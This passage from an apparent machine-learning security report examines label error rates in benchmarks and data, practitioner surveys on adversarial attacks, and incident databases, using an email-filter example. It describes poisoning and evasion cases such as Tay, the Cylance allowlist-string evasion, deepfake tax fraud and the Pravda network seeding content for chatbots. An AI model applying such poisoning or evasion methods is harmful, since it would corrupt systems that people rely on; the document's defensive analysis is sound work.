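This reversal is partly automatic, because a model that matches a wrong label cannot also match the corrected one. But it also suggests that larger models had learned more of the dataset's systematic errors, which could matter in noisier data. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the share of mislabelled pictures rose from 2.9% to 9%. They raised the share by removing correctly labelled pictures, so the calculation assumes that a noisier dataset would have more errors of the same kind.

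### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Recent audits have focused on language-model benchmarks, where the labels are the answer key. *Jais 3* (2026) describes an audit of Arabic benchmarks that removed 3,634 of 69,168 items, or 5.3%. The share ranged from 0.6% for a set of culture questions to 18.2% for a medical set. The researchers looked for errors among the items that strong models failed, so they would have missed a wrong answer that every model reproduced. They also cite a 2025 estimate by Gema and colleagues that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, contain errors.

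Wrong labels seem to be a particular problem in medical benchmarks, though the rates depend on the task. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) covers MedCalc, which tests whether models can calculate medical scores from patient notes. Five copies of an AI auditor checked each of the 1,047 test labels, and 279 labels (26.6%) were flagged as suspicious by at least four copies. Physicians agreed with the auditor in all seven of the reviews reported at that stage. This is encouraging, but seven reviews are a very small check on 279 cases.

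Errors are harder to define in preference data, where each item is a pair of chatbot answers and the label records which one a person preferred. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes a search that flagged 450 of the 8,552 test pairs in HH-RLHF, a well-known preference dataset. One language model confirmed 191 of these as errors. When two more models judged the same pairs, at least two of the three agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on only 38. The confirmed errors therefore make up 2.2%, 1.4% or 0.4% of the test set, depending on how much agreement one requires. Flagged labels were wrong only about 1.7 times as often as randomly chosen ones, so the search probably missed many errors.

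Removing wrongly labelled questions from a benchmark does not always change how it ranks models. *From Small to Large* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to audit 612 medical exam questions, including every question that all twelve models in the study had missed. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the answer key, still rejected the key's answer to 125 questions. Removing those questions raised each model's accuracy by two to three points but left the order unchanged, except that one of two tied models moved ahead.

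*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) found that some wrong labels in newer benchmarks had been copied from older datasets. Land searched for errors using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability along with the properties of each question. A question is suspicious if strong models fail it more often than weak ones. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged ones.

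Some of the most striking figures come from audits that looked mainly at questions models had failed, so they are not error rates for a whole benchmark. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that 59.4% of 138 programming problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. OpenAI chose those problems from a set of 500 because one of its models did not solve them consistently. The flawed problems, about 82 in all, are 16% of the full set, and the 362 problems left out of the audit may include more. OpenAI later found flaws in roughly 30% of the tasks in a related benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

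Label errors are concentrated among a model's apparent failures. Suppose 3% of a test's labels are wrong, and a model gets 97% of the correctly labelled items right but never matches a wrong label. It fails on 2.9% of all items through its own mistakes and on 3% because of the labels, so about half of its apparent failures are label errors. This share grows as the model improves. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) sampled labels from ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of pictures that an earlier model had trouble with, and found that about 41% were wrong. Reviewing a model's failures is therefore an efficient way to find wrong labels but a poor way to estimate their overall rate.

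### How wrong labels affect training

A model learns from many examples at once, so scattered errors can largely cancel out. Let p be the true share of spam among messages of some kind, and suppose that every label has the same chance τ of being wrong. The share labelled spam is then

p(1 − τ) + (1 − p)τ = τ + (1 − 2τ)p.

As long as τ is below one half, this share is above one half exactly when p is, so a filter that follows the majority of labels would make the same decisions as one trained on correct labels. With τ at 6%, a kind of message that is always spam gets the right label 94% of the time. The wrong labels make the pattern a little harder to learn, but with 200,000 messages a week the operators have plenty of data to compensate.

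The same number of errors can do much more harm if they are concentrated in one kind of message. Suppose 20,000 of the weekly messages are newsletters people want, and all 12,000 wrong labels are on those newsletters. The overall error rate is still 6%, but 60% of the newsletters are now labeled "spam", and the filter will learn to block them.

Real errors usually fall between these extremes. In the tobacco documents, Larson and Leach found wrong labels on 31.3% of the pages in the "letter" category but only 1.5% of those in "resume". Kolcz and Cormack also found that errors in email labels were concentrated in particular kinds of content. A team should therefore break down its error rate by class, and by any group of users or messages it has reason to worry about.

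Experiments on spam filters initially suggested that human errors were much worse than random ones. Sculley and Cormack (2008), in *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, found that noisy feedback could harm or even break the best filters of the time. Their fixes worked for random errors, but users' natural errors remained difficult to handle.

A year later, Cormack and Kołcz disputed this, arguing that the test labels had also contained errors, which made the filters look worse than they were. In their experiments, the filters handled natural noise about as well as random noise, although clean training data gave better results.

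They tested a support vector machine trained on volunteers' labels, once with its standard settings and once with a setting that made it fit the training labels less closely. They then measured both versions against three sets of test labels: one from other volunteers, one from the collection's organisers, and one that combined the outputs of all the filters in the study.

| Settings | Error on volunteers' labels | Error on organisers' labels | Error on combined labels |
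|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.71% | 5.99% | 5.37% |
| Less eager to fit | 6.76% | 1.82% | 0.85% |

On the combined labels, changing one setting reduced the error rate by more than 80%. The email filter's operators may therefore be able to reduce the damage from wrong labels without correcting them all.

### How wrong labels affect evaluation

Every wrong label in a test set can directly change the score. The less eager filter in the table has an error rate of 6.76% on the volunteers' labels but 0.85% on the combined ones. The lower figure is not necessarily correct, since filters that rely on similar clues may share mistakes. But Cormack and Kołcz found that the combined labels agreed with the organisers' labels better than the filter's own verdicts did, so the true error rate is probably much closer to the lower figure.

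If a classifier with two classes has a true error rate e, and a share r of the test labels are wrong, the measured error m must satisfy

|e − r| ≤ m ≤ e + r.

The measured error m is lowest when the model makes the same mistakes as the labellers, and highest when their mistakes never coincide. If the mistakes are independent, m = e(1 − r) + r(1 − e), where e is the model's true error rate and r is the fraction of labels that are wrong.

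The email filter is wrong on 5% of messages. If the operators tested it on users' labels, 6% of which are wrong, the measured error could be anywhere from 1% to 11%. If the filter's mistakes were independent of the users', it would be 10.4%, about twice the true rate. But the filter learned from the same users' labels, so it probably shares some of their mistakes. If all its errors fell on mislabeled messages, the measured error would be only 1%, and the test would count none of the filter's actual errors.

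Wrong labels can also make the worse of two models look better. Cormack and Kołcz describe two filters with true error rates of 0.5% and 1.0%. If 6% of the labels are wrong, the better filter's measured error rate could be between 5.5% and 6.5%, and the worse one's between 5.0% and 7.0%. A team relying on these measurements could therefore deploy the filter that makes twice as many mistakes.

Wrong labels in the tobacco documents may have misled researchers in this way for years. The best model's reported accuracy is 98.8%, but 10.5% of the labels are wrong. About half of the wrong labels are on pages that fit none of the 16 categories, and others are on pages that fit two. Still, 3.8% of pages have a wrong label and a clear correct alternative. If the test pages resemble the rest, the best model, which disagrees with only 1.2% of the labels, must have reproduced the wrong label on at least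 2.6% of pages. Larson and Leach also found that 35% of the test pages have a near-copy in the training data, which makes it easier for a model to reproduce their labels.

Errors in an answer key can also make a model look worse than it is. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Sol's average score on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test covering many disciplines, rose from 47% to 79% after experts removed flawed questions and corrected the grading.

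It makes sense, then, to be stricter about test labels than training labels. The operators can keep training on users' reports while testing the filter on a smaller set that experts have labelled carefully. Northcutt and colleagues recommend high-quality test labels even if the budget allows only lower-quality ones for training.

### Evidence from data in production

Public benchmarks are convenient to audit, but they may not resemble the data that companies use. Northcutt and colleagues expect many real-world datasets to be noisier than the benchmarks they studied, but they did not measure this. Their expectation is plausible, since researchers curate benchmarks fairly carefully.

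Cormack and Kołcz cite studies in which people explicitly asked to classify email messages made mistakes on 3% to 7% of them. They expect the rate to be higher for labels inferred from a "report spam" button, where every unreported message counts as legitimate. They also tested filters on 198,574 messages delivered to customers of a large email provider, each labelled by its recipient. The best filter's error rate was 4.49% when measured against the recipients' labels, but 1.07% against labels made by combining the filters. They took this as a sign of many random errors in the recipients' labels, similar in number to those in the public collection. Nobody had carefully relabelled these messages, so there was no independent check.

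Missing feedback is a particular problem for systems that learn from their users. *SURF* (2020) points out that a busy user may leave a classifier's mistake uncorrected, so the lack of a response does not mean agreement. The email filter's operators assume that users agree with how it classified any mail they don't report.

Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) studied data problems in general in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*. They interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa, all working in fields where mistakes can harm people or other living things, such as health care, farming and wildlife conservation. The researchers looked for "data cascades", in which a data problem causes a series of further problems later in the project.

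Of the 53 practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one cascade and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a project. The most common kind (54.7%) arose when a system trained on tidy data was used in the messier physical world. For example, eye disease models trained on clean images failed when new images had specks of dust on them. These cascades took the longest to appear, sometimes two to three years, and nearly always appeared after deployment. Cascades also began when developers made decisions about data without enough knowledge of the field, which 43.4% of practitioners described.

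One of those cases resembles the email filter's unreported spam. A team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike, but patrollers disputed its predictions. The team then learned that most poaching attacks were missing from the data. Relying on the model could have sent patrols to the wrong places and left other areas open to poachers.

The study explains well how a data problem can stay hidden, but it gives little evidence of how common wrong labels are. The 92% figure covers problems ranging from moving cameras to poor documentation, and it relies on what practitioners remembered and chose to report. Sambasivan and colleagues recruited these practitioners through professional networks and personal contacts, so the sample may not be typical of people in those fields, let alone of those building ordinary commercial systems.

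None of these sources gives a label error rate across a broad range of production systems, and the email measurements date from before 2010. The operators' 6% is within the 3% to 7% error range for people asked to classify mail. The operators' users don't have to label anything, so the true rate could well be higher, and only a review of the filter's own labels can determine it.

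## What practitioners report about attacks on their systems

The email filter's operators can count wrong labels in their own data, but if they have never noticed a poisoning campaign, they cannot estimate the chance of one that way. They need a base rate, meaning how often such attacks occur across comparable systems. Surveys of people who build machine learning systems are an obvious source, but many cover only what respondents worry about, and few cover what has happened to them.

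### What organisations worry about

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations and asked which attack from a list would affect them most. Ten chose poisoning, six model stealing, four backdoors and two adversarial examples. About half the answers concerned poisoning if backdoors are included. The published counts for the full list add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one attack, so at least one count is slightly off.

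This question is about impact, so an organisation could name poisoning as the most harmful attack and still think it will never happen. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect that publicity influenced the answers, because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to write offensive messages. Only five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, so many were ranking attacks they knew little about. The sample also leaned towards security-sensitive fields and included no startups.

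Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* and included an invented attack among the real ones as a check on their answers. In the invented attack, a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Participants rated it much less relevant than the real attacks, which suggests that most of them read the descriptions with some care, but a few still reported high concern about it.

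Concern also depends on what people have studied. Participants who said they knew about adversarial machine learning rated every real attack as more relevant than other participants did, although both groups had experienced about 0.5 circumventions of their AI systems on average. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) also found that concern was associated with education in security but not in machine learning. They surveyed only 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference, so their result is weak evidence even about concern.

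Larger industry surveys have the same limitation. In Darktrace's *The Attack Surface*, 34% of respondents named threats to a model's integrity, such as poisoning, as a top concern, and 61% named the exposure of sensitive data. Darktrace sells security software and benefits from such worries. According to the World Economic Forum's *The trends reshaping cybersecurity*, 87% of respondents thought AI-related vulnerabilities were the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025, though a fast-growing risk can still be rare.

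### What 139 practitioners had experienced

Grosse and colleagues also asked what had happened. Their question was whether participants had ever experienced a circumvention of their AI-based workflows, products or systems. Twenty-four people (17.3%) said yes, and the researchers asked them to describe the most severe case. The descriptions reduce the figure a great deal:

| What the 24 people described | People | Share of all 139 |
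|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 | 2.2% |
| Poisoning | 2 | 1.4% |
| A data breach | 6 | 4.3% |
| Another ordinary attack, such as theft of computing power | 4 | 2.9% |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 | 6.5% |

Only five people (3.6%) described an adversarial machine learning attack, and some of those cases are doubtful. One of the three evasion reports was about job seekers who spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances. The other two were about image recognition errors that led to dangerous path planning in autonomous vehicles, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused these errors on purpose.

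One of the two poisoning reports said only that systems had been retrained to give false outputs. The other described employees at a partner company who labeled training data. They felt threatened by automation and either stalled the work or sabotaged it, which harmed the models. Stalling only delays the data, but deliberately mislabeling it is poisoning. The employees needed no technical skill or stolen password to do this, because labeling was their job. A team that looks only for outside attackers would miss them, and their false labels could easily pass for carelessness.

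The five reports probably omit some attacks that participants had seen. Of the 24 people, 17 had experienced more than one circumvention, but the survey asked them to describe only the worst. Later in the questionnaire, someone mentioned an attack that is not among the five. Users tried out different comments to learn what set off abuse and spam detection models, then shared their findings so that others could evade the models. A spammer who probes the email filter with a few test accounts does much the same.

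### How uncertain the 3.6% is

Five cases are few enough for chance to matter a lot. The usual margin of error gives a range of 0.5% to 6.7%, but that method is unreliable for such small counts. The Wilson interval works better. If p is the observed share, n the number of people and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 5/139 and n = 139, the interval runs from about 1.5% to 8.1%.

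Classifying the replies adds further uncertainty. Without the two vehicle cases, the share falls to 3 in 139, or 2.2%, with an interval of 0.7% to 6.2%. If all nine unclear replies described adversarial attacks, the share would be 14 in 139, or 10.1%.

The interval is also valid only for a random sample of practitioners, and the 139 people were not one. Grosse and colleagues started with their own contacts, then sent direct messages to members of online communities, including one for a software toolkit that tests models against adversarial attacks. They did not pay participants, so people interested in the subject had more reason to answer. Nine people declined after seeing the questionnaire because they knew too little, had no experience of the topic or thought it irrelevant to their field. Another declined because of confidentiality, and people who decline for that reason may have more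 attacks to report than average.

If people who have seen an attack are twice as likely to take part as everyone else, the true rate behind the observed 3.6% would be 1.8%. If they are half as likely, because their employers forbid them to talk, the true rate would be about 7%. A larger sample recruited in the same way would narrow the interval but would not correct either error.

Up to 35 participants were academics with no industry experience, and the researchers note that this could make attacks look rarer than they are. If all five reports came from the other 104 participants, the share among them would be 4.8%.

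The question set no time limit, so 3.6% is not an annual rate either. If the answers covered three years of work on average, it would correspond to about 1.2% a year, but three is only a guess because the survey did not ask how many years the answers covered. The figure is also a share of people rather than systems, and one person may work on several systems, or several people on one.

### Whether size, sector or maturity makes a difference

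Grosse and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between the number of circumventions people had experienced and their organisation's size, sector or AI maturity (how far along it is in using machine learning). A team therefore can't use these findings to adjust the rate for its own kind of organisation.

This is weak evidence that they make no difference. The tests covered every kind of circumvention, including data breaches, because five adversarial attacks would have been too few to analyse. Even so, only 24 people had experienced any circumvention. The researchers compared just two sectors with everyone else, healthcare (18 people) and IT security (15 people). One of these groups reported an average of 1.0 circumventions against 0.44 for the others, and even this difference was not significant. The tests could easily have missed a real difference between sectors.

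The survey therefore gives the email filter's operators no reason to adjust their estimate for company size. Outsiders' access to the system is a better basis for adjusting it, though the survey did not test this factor.

Participants who had seen more circumventions, expected an attack or worked at organisations with more mature AI projects reported more protective measures, such as security testing and incident response plans. The number of defences reported in a survey may therefore partly reflect past attacks.

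### Why people dismiss an attack as irrelevant

Participants who considered an attack irrelevant could explain why in their own words. Grosse and colleagues sorted the explanations into categories, and these were the most common:

| Reason | Poisoning | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker cannot reach the data | 14 | 11 |
| The attack does not apply to this use | 9 | 10 |
| Nobody would have a motive | 8 | 7 |
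| The organisation has some defence in place | 5 | 4 |
| A person checks the data | 5 | – |
| The attack is hard to carry out | 3 | 3 |

Many of these reasons are sensible, but they depend on how well the person knows the system. One participant's training data came from clinical studies that the organisation ran itself, so outsiders had little opportunity to interfere. However, the later survey of attacker access found that many teams with closed training data had taken some of it from public sources. People with legitimate access can also be attackers, as with the partner's employees who sabotaged labels. Five of the people who dismissed evasion talked about the quality of their training data, which evasion does not affect.

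The three most common reasons for dismissing attacks do not apply to the email filter. Strangers write its inputs and many of its training examples, its purpose is to filter hostile mail, and spammers earn money by getting past it. Its operators could still argue that a particular attack is not worth the effort.

### When a faulty filter looks like poisoning

One participant described something "kind of like a poisoning attack" on a malware detection model. One malware family was so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than its predecessor, which affected deployment. The participant blamed a badly configured filter, not an attacker.

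Training reduces the average error over all examples, so a family that supplies a large share of them has a large influence on the result. The model may learn that family's peculiarities at the expense of everything else, and it can get worse even if every label is correct. A properly set up filter that limits how many similar samples enter the training set should prevent this.

The same thing could happen to the email filter. If one spam campaign sent 60,000 near-identical messages in a week, they would make up 30% of the training data. The retrained filter might then block ordinary messages that share the campaign's wording. This would look like availability poisoning from the accuracy figures alone, even though the spammer was only trying to sell something.

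A survey respondent who sees a model get worse after retraining could report it as poisoning or leave it out, depending on how far they investigated. The survey has only two poisoning reports, so one misjudgement would change the rate by half. The cause matters less for protection, because a limit on near-identical messages would reduce the damage from a large campaign whether or not the sender meant to affect the filter.

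### Why attacks may go unnoticed

People can report only the attacks they recognise. For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers about what keeps them from defending their models. They recruited through the freelancing platform Upwork without mentioning security in advance, which avoids some of the self-selection in the survey of 139. Nearly half of the interviewees did not know about adversarial machine learning. One had tested a model for such attacks before release, and none reported monitoring for them once a model was in use.

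Some of those who knew about the attacks misunderstood them. One interviewee believed that an attacker would have to break into the company's internal systems to use adversarial examples, even though the company let clients send inputs to its models over the internet. Sending inputs and seeing the outputs can be enough. Someone with this belief might well say in a survey that attackers have no access to the company's models.

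The obstacles were as much organisational as technical:

- Managers and clients rarely asked for protection against these attacks, so nobody had time to learn about them.
- Machine learning and security teams worked apart, and several interviewees assumed that the other team was responsible for the model.
- Specialists were expensive, and some defences reduce accuracy. An interviewee who worked on financial models said that a bank would not accept the loss.
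- Interviewees did not know of ready-made defences, and they found methods from research papers hard to reproduce.

Mink and colleagues did not set out to measure how common attacks are, and freelancers on one platform may not be typical. Still, the only interviewee with colleagues who specialised in machine learning security worked in defence, and said that the team saw such attacks "all the time". Defence systems probably attract more attacks, but this team was also better able to recognise them.

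If practitioners recognised only one attack in three, a reported rate of 3.6% would mean a true rate of about 11%. The one-in-three figure is illustrative, because nobody has measured the share they recognise.

Interviews and collected cases can show what attacks look like, but not how often they happen. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 practitioners for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* and found evidence of rudimentary attacks. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) combined earlier and newly collected reports into a set of 32 AI security incidents. Many resulted from a failure to follow established security and privacy practices. The researchers thought access control might help against direct attacks on AI. There is no count of the systems the 32 incidents came from, so their frequency cannot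 be calculated.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

The highest recent figure for poisoning comes from IO, a company that sells software for managing security compliance and so gains when businesses feel threatened. *The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025) presents IO's survey of 3,001 information security workers, 2,000 in the UK and 1,001 in the US, which IO says ran from 23 July to 7 August 2025. When asked what types of security incident their business had experienced in the past 12 months, 26% of respondents included "AI data poisoning".

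This survey does separate poisoning from ordinary breaches, but the figure is hard to believe. It would make poisoning more common than ransomware (19%) and social engineering (21%). In the same survey, 71% of respondents said their businesses had been fined over a data breach or a violation of data protection rules within a year.

These answers look even stranger next to official statistics. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), uses a representative sample of UK organisations. In the 12 months before the survey, 43% of businesses had identified a breach or attack, with 38% identifying phishing and 1% ransomware. Among large businesses, 69% had identified a breach or attack, which is less than the share of IO's respondents who reported a fine.

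Part of the gap is real, because businesses with security managers tend to be larger than the small firms that dominate the official sample, and IO also surveyed Americans. But size alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 19% and 1% for ransomware. When Grosse and colleagues read people's descriptions of what they had experienced, they found that about four fifths of the reported circumventions were something else or too vague to classify. Reports of "AI data poisoning" can't be checked this way when respondents only tick a box.

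According to the official survey's summary, about 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of those, 24% had practices to manage its security risks, which is roughly 7% of all businesses. The summary gives no rate for attacks on AI models.

IBM, which sells security products, sponsors an annual study of data breaches by the Ponemon Institute. The 2026 edition covers breaches at 602 organisations between March 2025 and February 2026, according to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated*. The figure for attacks aimed at AI models or applications is just over 20%, up from 13% in IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025). This is separate from the headline figure in IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), which mainly refers to attackers who used AI, for instance to impersonate someone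 with a deepfake.

Even the 20% covers much more than adversarial machine learning. The most common causes were compromised software interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%), according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) lists prompt injection and model inversion, which reconstructs private training data from a model's outputs, as the most expensive types of incident, but gives no separate share for evasion or poisoning.

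Every organisation in IBM's study had suffered a breach, so the 20% is the chance of an attack on AI given a breach. It cannot be multiplied by the official 43% to estimate the share of businesses that suffer such an attack each year, because the two studies describe very different events. The average breach in IBM's study cost $4.99 million, while UK businesses put the median cost of their most disruptive breach or attack at £0.

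### Which figures can serve as a base rate

| Figure | What it measures | Use as a base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 28 organisations (Siva Kumar and colleagues) | Which attack would do the most harm | None |
| 17.3% (Grosse and colleagues) | Practitioners who ever experienced any circumvention of an AI system | Too broad for evasion or poisoning |
| 3.6% (Grosse and colleagues) | Practitioners who described an adversarial attack | A rough start for practitioners in general, over an unknown number of years |
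| 26% (Muncaster) | UK and US security staff who selected "AI data poisoning" for the past year | None without a check of what they meant |
| Just over 20% (IBM) | Breached organisations that reported an attack on AI models or applications | Only for organisations that have had a serious breach, and only for attacks on AI of any kind |
| 43% (DSIT) | UK businesses that identified any cyber breach or attack in a year | Good for ordinary attacks on UK businesses |

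The 3.6% is the best of these figures for adversarial machine learning because someone read each description. It applies to people like the respondents, who were mostly at organisations in Europe and the United States and answered before language models came into wide use. It is therefore of little use for estimating how common prompt injection is. None of the surveys gives a rate for accidental labelling errors.

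The survey's 3.6% is not a useful guide to evasion of the email filter, because most of the surveyed systems don't face regular attackers, whereas people try to get past a spam filter every day. The filter's operators can learn more from a sample of the spam that reaches inboxes.

The operators have less evidence of their own about poisoning, so the survey is more useful here. Two cases among 139 practitioners give a rate of 1.4%, with an interval of 0.4% to 5.1%. One of those cases involved paid labellers, whom the filter does not use. But the filter is unusually exposed, so the operators can add to the poisoning entry: "Two of 139 practitioners described poisoning, over an unknown number of years. Our likelihood is probably higher because anyone with an account can label our data."

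## What incident records show about deployed systems

The survey of 139 practitioners produced only two descriptions of poisoning, both brief. Public incident records contain more cases and more detail, often including the attacker, the target and the amount of damage. The email filter's operators need to know what each record counts before they use it.

### Where the entries come from

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a case, and most submissions rely on news coverage. Several reports about one event count as a single incident. The database held 5,499 reports covering 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). Nearly every entry has a title, a date and the name of the organisation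 that allegedly ran the system. Other details, such as the attacker's intent or the cause of the failure, are optional and often missing.

MITRE ATLAS is much smaller because its case studies cover only attacks on AI systems. It had 15 case studies in October 2021, according to MITRE (2021), and 31 in 2025, according to Trend Micro, a security company that contributed one that year. By August 2026 it had 57, according to the training company EC-Council. The increase since 2025 doesn't show that attacks almost doubled, because MITRE (2026) had meanwhile made it easier to submit case studies and switched to monthly releases.

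Case studies can cover security tests and weaknesses outside the model, as well as crimes and attacks on models. In one of the earliest, a Microsoft red team (staff who attack their employer's systems to test them) tried to disrupt an internal service. Another, contributed by Trend Micro, describes a route into AI infrastructure through cloud software.

Vulnerability records list weaknesses, whether or not anyone has exploited them. The best known come from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which assigns identifiers to publicly known software flaws. Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that the programme suits AI models poorly. A CVE entry typically describes a flaw in code, while a model's weakness to altered inputs can depend on its architecture and weights, which companies may want to keep secret. Researchers know that models have such weaknesses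 but know little about how attackers exploit them in practice.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is meant to fill this gap. Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports in it. One report describes a real flaw that involved no attacker, in which a language model rated the mood of a neutral sentence differently depending on which country the sentence gave as a film's shooting location.

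### How many entries concern evasion, poisoning or wrong labels

No published count exists for adversarial attacks, data poisoning or label noise in the AI Incident Database. The closest figure is on the database's *MIT* page, which sorts 988 incidents into seven domains devised at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. "Privacy & Security", the domain that includes attacks on AI systems, has 76 incidents (7.7%). Some of those are leaks of personal data, so fewer than 76 are attacks.

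Other attacks may be filed under different categories. A theft that involved fooling a face recognition system might be filed under fraud. An attack that altered a road sign and caused a car to misread it could be filed under "lack of capability or robustness", which has 253 incidents and also covers ordinary malfunctions.

The MIT AI Risk Repository used a language model for this classification. The project reports that the model agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but still advises readers to treat the patterns as indicative and check them.

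In one version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, 51% of incidents were marked as intentional, but this mostly reflects people using AI to harm others rather than attacks on AI systems. Of the 426 incidents attributed to malicious actors, 329 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. For example, a criminal who clones a voice to deceive a bank customer uses the voice model without attacking it.

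A second classification covers the technical causes of incidents, which annotators infer from whatever the news reports contain. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists the five most common causes that annotators considered almost certain and the five most common that they considered probable. Failure to generalise to new situations is first in the almost certain list with 68 incidents, and the fifth cause has 36. A limited dataset is first in the probable list with 26, and the fifth cause has 15. Neither list includes an attack or a labelling error, so if wrong labels have their own category, it has at most 36 incidents as an almost certain cause and 15 as a probable one.

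An early ATLAS *Case Studies Page* lists the first 11 case studies. Judging by their titles, six appear to concern evasion, if a fraud against a face recognition system is counted. Two concern poisoning, of the chatbot Tay and of VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files. The other three are about a misconfigured server, a replicated language model and an attack on translation services. None is about accidental labelling errors.

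Larger figures need checking. Krawczyk and colleagues repeat a count of 500 adversarial attacks, 35.2% of them aimed at data, from a dataset that carries the ATLAS name. These cannot be ATLAS case studies, because ATLAS had only 57 several months later. The 35.2% is therefore not good evidence of the share of real attacks that involve poisoning.

### Tay, Cylance, a tax fraud and the Pravda network

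Four well-known cases show how much the word "attack" can cover:

| Case | Who was behind it | Harm | Machine learning used by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Twitter users | Offensive messages in public | None |
| Cylance, 2019 | Researchers who reported the weakness | None reported | None needed |
| Tax fraud in China | Criminals | About $77 million | Deepfakes |
| Pravda network | Publishers of pro-Kremlin websites | Unclear | None needed |

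In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations. Users soon got it to write racist messages. MITRE's *Case Studies Page* describes a coordinated attack in which users poisoned Tay's training data by exploiting its feedback loop. Raff and colleagues point out that Microsoft let the model update itself from live tweets without anyone approving the changes.

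Tay is probably the best-known example of successful poisoning, but it is unclear how many of its offensive messages it had learned and how many it only repeated. Users could get Tay to repeat a sentence by asking it to, which does not require any change to the model. In either case, the attackers needed no special skills. The email filter also learns from strangers' reports, but these take effect only after a week, which gives the operators time to check them.

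Cylance sold antivirus software that used machine learning to recognise malware and a list of harmless programs to avoid false alarms. Researchers extracted the list, copied text strings associated with it into malicious files, and found that the detector then rated those files as harmless. They told the company, which changed the product. Raff and colleagues found no confirmation that criminals had used the method, but anyone with a home copy of the software could have developed it.

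They also note that the researchers had rediscovered an old attack on spam filters, in which spammers add words that are common in legitimate mail. The operators of the email filter have already tested for this attack by adding ordinary text to spam, and the case is a good reason to repeat the test with phrases from senders the filter trusts.

The tax fraud did cause serious harm. A government office in China used face recognition to verify people who submitted invoices. Criminals obtained photographs of other people, made deepfakes that responded to the system's checks as a live person would, and submitted invoices under the stolen identities. MITRE puts the losses at over $77 million. Raff and colleagues give the same figure and cite a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* article, so both figures may come from one source.

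MITRE calls this an adversarial attack, but it differs from those in most research papers because the deepfake showed the very face the criminals wanted the system to recognize. The recognition model may therefore have worked as intended, while the check for a live person failed. Making the model more robust to small changes in pixels would not have helped. Raff and colleagues suggest registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key.

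The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. Critics suspect that its publishers want to influence chatbots more than human readers. A chatbot might repeat one of the claims because the pages were in its training data, which would be data poisoning, or because it found a page by searching the web while answering. In the second case, the model is unchanged, and the developer can solve the problem by removing the sites from the search results. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, make a similar distinction for AI agents, which may read tampered material while doing a task, long after training.

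A chatbot's repetition of a claim published by the Pravda network is not enough to show that the network poisoned the model. If the answer links to a Pravda page, the chatbot probably used search. To show that poisoning worked, someone would have to turn search off and compare the model with one trained without Pravda pages. Even then, the model could have learned the claims from the many other websites that carry them.

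### Six reasons to doubt a case

Raff and colleagues examined eight cases that others had presented as real-world attacks. They took most of them from ATLAS, leaving out any that lacked an independent source or relied only on human effort, and added some well-known papers that claimed to be practical. They then marked each case with the reasons, if any, for doubting that it represented a serious risk:

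| Reason for doubt | Cases |
|---|---|
| The attacker had an easier way to the same goal | Hat that defeats face recognition |
| The attack would not achieve what a real attacker wants | Copying a translation model, hat, Proofpoint, fooling a voice check |
| Measures outside machine learning would largely prevent it | Tax fraud, voice check |
| It took place only in an academic setting with prepared data | Translation model, hat, voice check |
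| Academics attacked a real or realistic system without malice | Translation model |
| A third party reported the weakness and the victim fixed it | Cylance, leaked face recognition data, Proofpoint |

The hat illustrates the first two reasons. Its wearer sticks a printed pattern on the front to avoid being recognised. But the pattern is so conspicuous that it could attract attention, and the method worked much less well on other recognition models.

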